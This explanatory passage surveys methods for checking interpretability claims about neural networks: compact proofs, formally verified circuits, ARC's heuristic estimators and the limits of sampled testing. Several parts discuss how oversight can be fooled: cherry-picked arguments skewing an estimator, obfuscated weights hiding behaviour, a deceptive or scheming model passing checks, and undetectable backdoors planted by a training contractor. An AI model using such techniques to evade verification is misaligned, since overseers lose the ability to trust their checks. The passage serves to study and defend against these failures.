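The networks all work in much the same way. The attention head gives each number a weight and outputs a weighted average of what it copies from them. Increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so a number that is larger by five gets about 480 times the weight. The largest number therefore dominates the average. The order of the numbers and a direct path from the last number to the output hardly matter.

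For the input (10, 20, 50, 30), a mixture of 10 and 20 cannot pull the answer away from 50 more than the worse of the two could alone, because the head takes a weighted average. If the network is right on the relevant sequences made of 50, 30 and 10, and on those made of 50, 30 and 20, it must also be right on this one. A proof therefore has to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are 63 × 64 × 65 / 3 = 87,360 ways to choose these. For each choice, the program tries the possible numbers of copies and assumes the least favourable order.

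Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the number of operations it takes grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%. The same number of operations would be enough to run the model on about four of the 16.8 million inputs.

Shorter proofs rely on small numbers getting very little weight. The program groups all numbers that are at least a given distance below the largest, and assumes that the most harmful of them is present. If the largest number is 50, the last number is 30 and the distance is 5, a single check covers more than 6,000 sequences in which 50 occurs once. If the check fails, the program counts all those sequences as wrong, even though the network may get most of them right.

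The table gives averages over the 151 networks for some of the 102 strategies.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic proof | 34 million | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Grouping small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, with cruder algebra | 2 million | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Grouping, with simplified attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% | 2¹² |
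| Grouping, with a simplified direct path | 2 million | 63.3% | 2¹³ |
| The same, with cruder algebra | 2 million | 0.0003% | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof also works for longer inputs. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, it guaranteed 88.4% on average and took less than two minutes.

### What length and tightness measure

Gross and colleagues judge a proof by its length (the number of operations needed to check it) and its tightness (the guaranteed accuracy divided by the true accuracy). The time taken to find the proof does not count, as Gross explains in Filan's podcast interview *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025). An AI explainer could search for months for a proof that a person could check in a few seconds. Topos Institute's slides *Compact Proofs* (2024) list a trustworthy automated pipeline for discovering explanations as one of the motives for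 the work.

They interpret a proof's length as a measure of understanding, since a proof has to enumerate whatever the explanation leaves open. The last column of the table therefore counts the numbers that each proof must look up. Running every input treats the network as a list of 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof needs only five tables with 12,800 entries in total.

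Tightness is meant to measure faithfulness, because the program uses the worst case for everything the explanation gets wrong or omits. Some direct evidence supports this. Several strategies replace the attention scores with one simple pattern in which the score depends only on how large a number is. Networks whose scores were closer to this pattern tended to get tighter bounds from proofs of the same length. In the strategy with the clearest trend, closeness to the pattern accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness.

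But the tightness of the bound also depends on the quality of the algebra. Suppose a program has to bound y + (−y), where y lies between −10 and 10. The sum is always 0, but a program that bounds each term separately gets a lower bound of −20, because it lets y take two values at once. Avoiding this kind of loss raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%, with the same understanding of the network and about the same number of operations. For the simplified direct path, better algebra raised a useless bound to 63.3%. A loose bound can therefore mean that the explanation is false, or just that nobody has found a good way to use it.

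A tight bound is evidence only for the parts of an explanation that its proof uses. The cubic proof relies on the network's separate paths and on the small effect of order, but not on the claim that larger numbers get more attention. If an explainer claimed instead that smaller numbers get more attention and submitted the same proof, the guarantee would still be 95.3%.

Proof length and the tightness of the bound also have to be considered together. Running the network on every input gives a perfect bound without any understanding of the network. Across all the strategies, proofs that used more understanding had looser bounds on average, because they simplified the network more. The better of two explanations is therefore the one that gives a tighter bound at the same proof length, or a shorter proof of the same bound.

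### Small errors that could all add up

The main obstacle is noise. If a thousand small errors of +0.01 or −0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.3 in magnitude. Without information about the signs, a proof must allow for a sum as large as 10.

Gross and colleagues encountered this problem in the attention scores. The scores form a 64-by-64 table, which is the product of four matrices, and the simple pattern accounts for nearly all of the table. After they removed this pattern and other regular parts from the matrices of one network, the remainders looked random. They multiplied the remainders together and found that these could change the difference between two scores in the same row by at most 1.85. Raising a number by one raises its score by about 7, so the remainders could not reverse the order of two scores even when the numbers differ by only one.

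However, this multiplication is one of the expensive steps that a short proof has to avoid. Cheaper methods gave much larger error bounds:

- Multiplying the largest factors by which each of the four matrices can stretch a vector gave 43. The proof can then be sure of the order only for numbers at least 7 apart.
- Carrying the largest possible differences through the matrices one at a time gave 97, which requires numbers to be 14 apart.
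- A still cheaper measure of each matrix's overall size gave 2,732. This is more than the whole range of scores, so the proof could not be sure that 63 gets more attention than 0.

When Gross and colleagues used the bound of 97 instead of a bound below 8 that takes more computation, the guaranteed accuracy for this network dropped from 63.5% to 29.3%. The network was the same in both cases and almost always right.

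Every additional layer can magnify the errors from the layers before it. Write εₗ for the error bound after layer l, Kₗ for the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and rₗ for the new error it adds. Then

εₗ ≤ Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + rₗ

If K is 2 and r is 0.1 at every layer, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 1.5 after four and about 410 after twelve.

Researchers disagree about whether this problem can be solved. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why a network's errors don't accumulate. Gross nevertheless told Filan in March 2025 that he had not found a fundamental obstacle to scaling, and that he was advising projects that fine-tune networks to suppress the noise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list a forthcoming paper by Jaburi and colleagues on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretation. A proof about a fine-tuned network would not cover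 the original, so developers would have to deploy the fine-tuned version. Some of the noise comes from circuits that do useful work elsewhere, and Gross thinks those would have to be rearranged rather than suppressed.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work, considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. It sees compact proofs as a step towards alternatives such as heuristic arguments, which do not require assuming the worst about noise.

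### Beyond the largest number

Wilson Wu and colleagues applied compact proofs to the networks for group arithmetic, which two earlier teams had explained in conflicting ways. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) claims that the networks represent each group element as a matrix and multiply the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) instead explains the networks in terms of subsets of the group called cosets.

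In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu and colleagues turned their own, more detailed explanation into proofs and obtained good bounds for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which they failed to get bounds turned out, on examination, not to fit the explanation, so in these cases the proof failed because of a real mismatch and not just weak algebra. The more detailed explanation also gave tighter bounds at the same proof length.

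People had to write all these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them from a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activations of many layers from a single set of features. The proof treats the features as if they acted separately, then uses the layer-by-layer inequality above to bound the error from their interactions.

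The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. The bound was informative within a single feed-forward layer, but for the whole model the errors were so large that it guaranteed nothing. The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty on interactions. In the middle layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. The penalty should make tighter proofs possible, but it has not yet produced a useful bound for the whole model.

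### Circuits with provable guarantees

Another line of work proves that a circuit agrees with the network it came from. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) start with a whole network and remove components one at a time for as long as the remaining circuit behaves the same. Researchers usually check this on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead connect the network and the circuit to a shared input and use a verifier, a program that can prove statements about every point in a region. The verifier must prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a tolerance δ for any image within a small distance of the given images.

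The tests used small networks for four image datasets. Circuits found by sampling stayed within the tolerance throughout the region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The proved circuits always did, because the procedure keeps any component whose removal it cannot prove safe. They were only slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, they averaged 19.2 components, compared with 16.5 for circuits found by sampling, but each took about 50 minutes to find instead of a quarter of a second.

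A search that removes components one at a time can get stuck when two components cancel each other, because the circuit fails if either is removed alone but works if both are removed. Hadad and colleagues prove that their simple search cannot get stuck this way if the guarantee covers a suitable range of both inputs and replacement values.

These proofs establish that the rest of the network can be switched off near certain images, without establishing what the circuit computes.

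*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies verifiers to the networks that supply features, such as sparse autoencoders. It proves a limit on how far the rebuilt activations can be from the real ones when synonyms replace words in a sentence. For an autoencoder on GPT-2, the limit on the error in any single activation was typically no more than 1 in layer 1, but much higher in later layers. Searches for bad cases also found larger errors in the later layers, so the higher limits cannot be due only to the verifier overestimating the error.

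Training the autoencoder with the verifier in mind lowered the limit by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest. Part of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases when one word was replaced by a synonym.

Ladner and Althoff had to treat each layer separately because verifiers cannot yet propagate a whole region of inputs through a full language model. Researchers have so far proved a whole network's accuracy only for toy networks, such as the one-layer transformers that find the largest number. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes both compact proofs and verified circuits as limited to small models.

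### Which property, and over which inputs

An accuracy of at least 95.3% over all sequences allows errors on about 787,000 of them. If someone had tampered with the network so that it failed whenever the first two numbers were 13 and 7, this would affect only 4,096 sequences, so the bound could not rule it out. Ruling out a backdoor like this requires proving a property other than average accuracy.

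The method can also handle properties other than average accuracy. The program bounds the accuracy on each group of inputs before it combines the results, so a tester can give dangerous groups more weight or require every group to pass. Gross told Filan that this takes no new proof strategy, although the bounds may be much worse. For average accuracy alone, a proof is hardly worth the effort, because the 18,400 random trials that give a margin of one percentage point for an intervention score would give the same margin for accuracy, which is tighter than the cubic proof's bound.

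The theorem is much harder to write for a language model. Gross and colleagues can bound any score that has a formal definition, but nobody has a formula for whether an answer is honest or harmless. If a classifier supplies the score, the theorem is about the classifier's outputs, including its mistakes. The input distribution is also a problem. Every input made of four numbers from 0 to 63 can be listed, but a proof about a language model might cover only the texts in a particular dataset, and it would then guarantee nothing about other prompts.

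## Heuristic arguments as a standard between proof and sampling

A proof has to allow for all of a network's small errors pointing the same way, even if their signs look random. A heuristic argument treats the signs as unrelated unless someone finds a connection between them. The Alignment Research Center hopes that such arguments can cover networks too large for useful proofs and can explain a network's behaviour, which running it on random inputs does not.

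### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a rule that mathematicians already use informally. If you know nothing about how two events A and B are related, estimate

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) · P(B)

and revise the estimate if a relation turns up. For two quantities, the same rule is E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y], where E is the average.

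The main example is twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, which is roughly 1 in 9 when N is 10,000. If whether x is prime is independent of whether x + 2 is prime, both are prime for about 1 in 85 values of x near 10,000, and there are about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes up to N. This count grows without limit as N increases, so we would expect infinitely many pairs.

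The same argument predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, which is false. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. For twin primes, accounting for evenness raises the estimate, because if x is odd, so is x + 2, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

Fermat's Last Theorem shows that such arguments can work well in some cases and fail badly in others. Christiano and colleagues put the chance that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has any solution in positive whole numbers at 2.8% for n = 4 and 0.14% for n = 5, and neither equation has one. For n = 3, the same reasoning implies that a solution is certain to exist, but there are none. The reasoning fails because every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a fixed formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are none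 at all. The estimate allowed for chance under its assumptions, but not for the possibility that an assumption was wrong.

### Heuristic estimators

A *heuristic estimator* is a program that would carry out this kind of reasoning. It takes a formula for some number Y and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₖ, and returns a best guess, G(Y | π₁, …, πₖ). G always returns an estimate, which further arguments can change, whereas a proof checker gives no result until it receives a complete proof.

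*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an example in which Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without any arguments, G should treat each of the twenty digits as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, which gives an estimate of 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that √101 begins 10.049875 shows that the first of the twenty digits is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. Once G has a proof for every digit, it returns the true sum, 78.

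The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate of X + Y should be the sum of its estimates of X and Y, it should respect proofs, and irrelevant arguments should not change its estimates. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six, so ARC has worked on estimators for particular kinds of computation.

For neural networks, these estimators pass summary statistics from layer to layer instead of inputs. For example, suppose a tiny network's input x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Two hidden units compute a = max(x, 0) and b = max(−x, 0), and the output is y = max(a + b − 1, 0). The goal is to estimate the average of y.

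- *Mean propagation* tracks only averages. Those of a and b are both 0.399, so a + b − 1 comes to −0.202 and the estimate for y is 0.
- A better method also tracks variances, which are 0.341 for a and for b. If a and b are independent, a + b − 1 has a variance of 0.682. For a bell curve with this variance and a mean of −0.202, the average of y is 0.238.
- *Covariance propagation* also tracks how a and b vary together. They are never both positive, so the average of ab is 0 and their covariance is 0 − 0.399² = −0.159. This lowers the variance of a + b − 1 to 0.363 and the estimate to 0.153.

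The true average is 0.167. The remaining error comes from treating a + b as bell-shaped, when it is the absolute value of x. Means and covariances are the first two orders of a series of statistics called *cumulants*, and the higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. Cumulant propagation tracks as many orders as the available computing power allows.

In a network with thousands of units, tracking every covariance may take too much computation, but the estimator can use an explanation π to identify which ones matter. π need not be human-readable. ARC expects it to be written in a formal language and to be as large as the network, so a good estimate is not evidence for an English description such as "the colour blue".

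### Surprise accounting

Checking every input is also a valid argument, so an estimator needs some other way to recognise a good explanation. Christiano and colleagues suggest adding the surprise that remains after an explanation to the surprise within the explanation itself. In its crudest form, the total in bits is

surprise = |π| − log₂ G(φ | π)

where |π| is the length of the explanation and G(φ | π) is the probability it gives to the behaviour φ. Suppose a circuit with ten input bits outputs 1 on all 1,024 inputs. If the outputs were coin flips, this would have a probability of 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, which is 1,024 bits of surprise. An exhaustive check makes the behaviour certain, but it has 1,024 steps that each happened to come out as 1, so the total is no lower. If someone can show in 30 bits that the circuit computes "p or not p" for some intermediate value p, the total drops to 30.

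ARC calls this *surprise accounting*. Like the length of a compact proof, it penalises explanations that rely heavily on brute-force enumeration. The formula treats every step as equally surprising, which Christiano and colleagues consider unreasonable, but they had no exact measure to replace it.

### What makes an estimate mechanistic

ARC wants estimates that follow from the structure of a network, and calls them *mechanistic*. It has no formal definition of the word, but Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example. A network takes inputs of n bits. An argument suggests that its average output is 0, and reveals nothing else about its structure. The estimator then runs 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. It must answer

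100 / 2ⁿ

because it knows 100 of the outputs and has no structural reason to change its guess about the others. If n is 20, the answer is about 0.0001. Someone who treated the 100 inputs as a sample would answer 1.

If the network always outputs 1, the sampler is right and the mechanistic estimate is badly wrong. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts this because it believes such a network must have a short explanation, and the estimator may answer 1 once it receives that explanation. The rule against generalising from samples is meant to guard against networks that behave well on the inputs people try but differently on others. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* also applies the rule to the parts of a network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, the estimator may not assume they are correlated in general. Simulation scores and interchange intervention accuracy are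 not mechanistic in this sense, since both generalise from sampled inputs.

An estimate can be more accurate if it doesn't generalise from the values checked to the rest. Suppose every whole number up to 2³⁰ has the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value. A sampler that checks 1,000 random numbers will typically be off by about 0.03. A mechanistic estimator can instead presume that the values behave like independent coin flips, so it starts with an estimate of 0, and the 1,000 values it checks barely change it. If the presumption is right, its typical error is about 0.00003, a thousand times smaller. The presumption was unproven when ARC gave this example, but ARC noted that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's Lean-checked proof of that hypothesis, from November 2026, implies that the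 values cancel out almost as well as coin flips do.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted a benchmark for its estimators, which is to do at least as well as sampling. Write M(x) for the output of a network with weights θ on input x. Averaging 1/ε² random runs gives an estimate of E[M(x)] with an expected squared error of ε² · Var[M(x)]. With ε = 0.01, for example, this takes 10,000 runs. A first version of the *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π not much longer than θ, such that for every ε

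- G takes at most about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network,
- (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var[M(x)],
- G is mechanistic.

This version has a loophole. The explanation could just be the answer, say "0.4937", and G could copy it out. This would meet the time and error conditions without explaining anything.

ARC closes the loophole by asking about randomly chosen contexts. The network now takes two inputs, c and x. Someone fixes π first, then draws c at random, and G must estimate the average over x for that c. For a chess program, c could be a starting position and x the random choices made during the game. The error condition becomes

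E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]]

If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible questions, far too many for π to list the answers. The condition applies on average over c because some contexts are too hard. For example, if c could be any computer program for the network to run, π could not explain every program in advance.

The principle requires an estimator only to match sampling, because parts of a network may have no structure to find. Suppose an output depends on 1,024 effectively random values and there is time to check 512. Even a perfect explanation can't help much with the other 512. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling in all cases to do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

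An explanation may exist but be impossible to find, so ARC has a second version called "train and explain". For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that sees the same random choices, takes about as long, and produces π. This version also averages the error over training runs. Training and explaining a network would take about twice as much computation as training it alone.

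### Wide random networks

ARC's most complete result so far, from May 2026, concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. Each unit in an MLP applies a fixed function to a weighted sum of the whole previous layer. They used cumulant propagation to estimate each network's average output on inputs drawn from a bell curve.

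One run of a network with n units per layer takes about n² operations, so sampling needs about n²/ε² operations for a mean squared error of ε². The best algorithm needs about n/ε². At a width of 256 that would be 256 times fewer, apart from constant factors. The theorem holds under several conditions:

- The number of layers stays fixed while the width grows.
- The units apply polynomial functions.
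- The target ε² is no larger than about 1/n².
- The error is an average over random weights, so the estimate for a particular network can be worse.

The experiments used the more common function max(z, 0), which is not a polynomial. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimated the true averages from 17 billion samples per network. At a width of 256 and for the same number of operations, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. The comparison counts arithmetic operations, but other steps take up most of the current code's running time.

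Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most about (L/n)ᴷ, times a factor that depends on K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is their width and K is the highest order of cumulant tracked. With four layers of 256 units, L/n is 1/64, so each further order should reduce the error a lot. Further orders needn't help if the four layers have only four units each, since L/n is then 1, and in the experiments tracking more cumulants sometimes made the estimates for narrow networks worse. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling as the depth grows without limit, or for a fixed narrow width as the required error goes to zero.

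Trained networks are harder still, because training creates relations between the weights, and the theorem assumes there are none. In a small trial, the team trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, using estimated errors instead of sampled ones. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees stop applying once the weights are no longer random. ARC had also reported partial progress in 2025 on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changed only the last layer of weights.

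In the discussion under Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC acknowledges that it cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks by its own standard. It would regard success on AlgZoo as a huge milestone. AlgZoo is its collection of small trained models, including one with 432 parameters.

### Selective arguments

An explainer can mislead a heuristic estimator using only correct proofs, by choosing which ones to submit. In the square-root example, the twenty digits add up to 78, and the nine digits that are 5 or higher account for 60 of that. If the explainer submits only the proofs for these nine, the estimator counts 4.5 for each of the other eleven and returns 109.5. If it submits only the proofs for the other eleven, the estimate is 58.5.

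Christiano and colleagues expect that valid arguments can make any estimator's estimates worse, however good the estimator is. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and nothing more is known, so the best guess for A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the guess to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate further from the truth. This can happen by accident, and someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find some. Christiano and colleagues include an appendix on cherry-picking, with examples in which selected arguments keep an estimator from reaching a reasonable answer in any finite time.

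A proof checker does not have this weakness, because a valid proof stays valid whatever anyone adds to it and whatever its author's reasons for choosing it. With heuristic arguments, a rival who found the missing proofs could submit them and bring the estimate back to 78. But for a large network, nobody could be sure that all the important arguments had been submitted.

The 2024 paper looks for a formal property that would make an estimator combine arguments sensibly. Its starting point is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, then

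G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

When the estimator predicts what its estimate will be after it receives more arguments, the prediction should equal its current estimate. Before it receives the proof for √101, for instance, it should predict that the proof will leave its estimate at 90 on average. A selective explainer breaks the spirit of this rule by looking at the digits before choosing Π, so anyone who knows how the explainer chooses can predict the direction of the error.

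The rule is hard to use because an estimator could satisfy it artificially by treating questions about its own output as a special case. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore tried requiring that errors average out over a known collection of problems. In one test, they combined three estimates of a large sum of products as this requirement suggests, and the result was sometimes negative even though every product was zero or positive. The choice of collection was also arbitrary. They rejected this approach but had no satisfactory replacement.

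They list cherry-picked arguments as a separate unsolved problem. Either the estimator must detect the selection, or some measure of quality must give the argument a lower score. Surprise accounting could help with the second, since it adds a penalty for every computation in an argument, so short explanations score better than long lists of convenient facts. They concede that it would not stop such a list from skewing the estimate.

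The matching sampling principle does not protect against a misleading explainer either, because ARC does not require G to check that π is true. Training might, for example, have tried many sets of weights and kept one whose average output is unusually high by pure chance. The explaining algorithm would have access to this fact but could only state it without proof, and G would have to accept it. ARC considers this acceptable because the guarantee covers the explaining algorithm and G together. The explaining algorithm must therefore be trusted, and a π from any other source comes with no guarantee. ARC estimates that a version with checkable explanations would have to let G run longer by a factor of the size of θ, which is a factor of a billion for a network with a billion weights.

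### Obfuscated weights and watching training

Even an honest explainer might be unable to find an explanation in the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe in *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way to scramble two programs that do the same thing so that nobody can efficiently tell the results apart. Suppose someone takes a circuit that always outputs 1, changes its output on one secret input, and scrambles it. Christiano and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, nobody could efficiently distinguish the result from a scrambled copy of the unchanged circuit. So nobody could efficiently prove from the scrambled code that the unchanged circuit always outputs 1, even though it does.

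A network is also a program, so someone could in principle scramble its weights in the same way. ARC concludes that analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. It proposes watching training instead and recording each new structure as it enters the weights, just as someone who saw a program before its author scrambled it can still explain what it does.

An outside tester who receives only the finished weights therefore cannot use the method, and one who also receives a record of the training has to trust that the record is complete and genuine.

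It is also unclear what the observer should write down. ARC's example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine the whole network, so a short program describes it completely. But running that program means repeating the training. ARC currently guesses that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. ARC says it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of turning structure into advice for an estimator, and that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

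### Objections and odds

A theorist who left ARC in January 2025 was sceptical that the plan could work and published a detailed list of obstacles. One obstacle is that some facts have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training texts do, and an explanation can only record this as a fact about the data. But if an explanation may include unexplained facts, it might also include "the model behaves well when asked", and this could be accepted even if the model were being deliberately deceptive.

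ARC has since taken a bolder position. It now holds that everything in a purely computational setting, such as one chess program playing another, has an explanation, and that we should accept unexplained facts only about data from the outside world. It would prefer the simplest such facts. That one name follows another is a simple fact, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model. ARC defends treating data and models differently by arguing that models, unlike nature, have been optimised by training to look good to people. ARC has spent little time on the details, and most of the evidence so far comes from settings with no real data.

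The former ARC theorist also doubted that an explanation of limited size would cover the right things. Scheming might not affect the model's performance in training, but the same could be true of countless harmless details, so it is unclear why the explanation would include scheming and leave out the rest. ARC used to think it would have to solve this problem. It now wants a single explanation, about as large as the model, that covers all the structure the model has learned. The estimator would use computing time to handle the unstructured detail. This removes the need to choose what to include, but makes the explanation much harder to find.

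A commenter on *Returning to ARC* objected that no fact about a network's computation determines what counts as deception or as serving someone's purposes. An estimator can indeed estimate only quantities that someone has formally defined. It would not output the statement that a chess program isn't trying to win, but according to ARC, its estimate of the program's chance of winning would drop in games where the program isn't trying, which would be enough to notice the problem. For a language model, someone would first have to define the equivalent of winning.

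When Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026, he described its plan as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that a search like the one that trains a network could also find an explanation of it. He puts the second at less than 50-50. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations of trained models automatically, extending them to real-world data, and answering questions that cannot be answered by sampling. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

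## What a test on sampled inputs leaves unchecked

Unlike ARC's mechanistic estimators, most tests of explanations generalise from sampled inputs, which leaves two gaps. The network may behave differently on untested inputs, and it may contain parts that the explanation doesn't mention. For example, the explanation of a network that decides on loan applications might be that a higher income makes approval more likely. This could be false for a kind of applicant missing from the test, or it could be true for every applicant but omit that postcode also matters.

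### What zero failures allow

Suppose a tester draws n inputs at random, and the explanation correctly predicts the network's behaviour on all of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still gives a clean run 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. A rate that high would mean about 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take about 3 billion trials without a failure. If an explanation fails on one input in a million, 10,000 trials will miss the failure about 99% of the time.

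The bound holds only for inputs from the same distribution as the test. Suppose one application in 10,000 is written in Welsh, and the explanation is wrong about all of these. There is a 37% chance that the 10,000 trials include no Welsh application. If the bank then expands in Wales and the share rises to 5%, the explanation fails on 5% of applications, more than 160 times the bound.

If no input is more than k times as likely in use as it was in the test, the failure rate can be at most k times as high, so the test still gives a weaker bound. Here k is 500, so the limit is 15%. The test gives no bound if some of the new inputs could never have appeared in it, or if someone deliberately chooses inputs on which the network misbehaves.

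### Explanations that fit only one dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activate individual neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 was most active on those about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, it was most active on those about historical events introduced by a date, and among sentences from novels, on those about people taking out documents and other objects. Someone who saw the top sentences from only one source would have had little reason to doubt the explanation they suggested. Across four datasets, the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each.

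Random directions in activation space looked just as meaningful as neurons. Two annotators both found a pattern in the ten sentences with the highest activations for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions, but in only 14% of random sets of ten sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the datasets, each of which covers a small part of possible English. Within each part, similar sentences have similar activations, so the top ten in almost any direction will resemble one another. Oikarinen and colleagues think that looking only at the strongest activations is another cause.

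Explanations of mechanisms can fail in the same way. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close 20 types of bracket in the right order. They then simplified an attention head by keeping only the main directions in its activations, as researchers often do before interpreting a head. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. A different simplification, which made the head attend to a single token, also failed to match the original, but by doing slightly better on deeply nested brackets.

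Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. When they simplified one head that helps to repeat earlier words, the simplified and original models agreed on 75% of repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in the other languages. They found no gap on more deeply nested Java code.

Circuits can also depend on the examples used to find them. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reran the search for a circuit on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and kept only the components it selected almost every time. The resulting circuit provably stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces a limited number of examples. In the main image experiments, the limit was one example.

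A stable circuit can still match the network poorly. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, circuits for individual classes recognised their own class 94% of the time, while the full network was correct 7% of the time. Anani and colleagues count this as an improvement, but the circuits are poor explanations of the network here because they must disagree with it on at least 87% of these photographs.

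A network may use the same mechanism even when different data yield different circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that were continuing repeated sequences of tokens. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found only with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their method could detect a real difference in mechanism, they applied it to small transformers trained to use two separate rules, and it detected the difference. If new data yield a different circuit, the original explanation should therefore be tested on those data before it is rejected.

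### Regions too small to sample

Some explanations cover only inputs close to a particular one, for example "among applicants like you, the network approves everyone who earns over £30,000". *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines how much data an auditor needs to check such explanations. The auditor sees only a random sample of inputs, with the network's decision and the explanation for each. The auditor can therefore check an explanation only if the sample includes other inputs from the region it covers.

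It has been proved that if the smallest region contains a fraction λ of all inputs, the auditor may need a sample size roughly proportional to 1/λ, and that a sample of about this size is enough. For example, if the smallest region contains one input in a million, the auditor may need millions of inputs.

Regions can be far smaller than that. In one of their examples, the data lie on three nested spheres in d dimensions, and the classifier separates the middle sphere from the other two. A linear explanation for a ball around a point on the outer sphere either is wrong on at least a sixth of the data in the ball or covers at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of all the data. In 20 dimensions, that fraction is less than one in a billion.

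A tester who can run the network on inputs they choose avoids this limit, because they can generate as many inputs within the region as they like. They still have to know what realistic inputs in that region look like.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Choosing the inputs does not help if someone has hidden the failures well enough. A *backdoor* lets a person who knows a secret change a network's output by slightly altering its input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company could secretly sell customers advice on which digits to change in their applications to guarantee approval.

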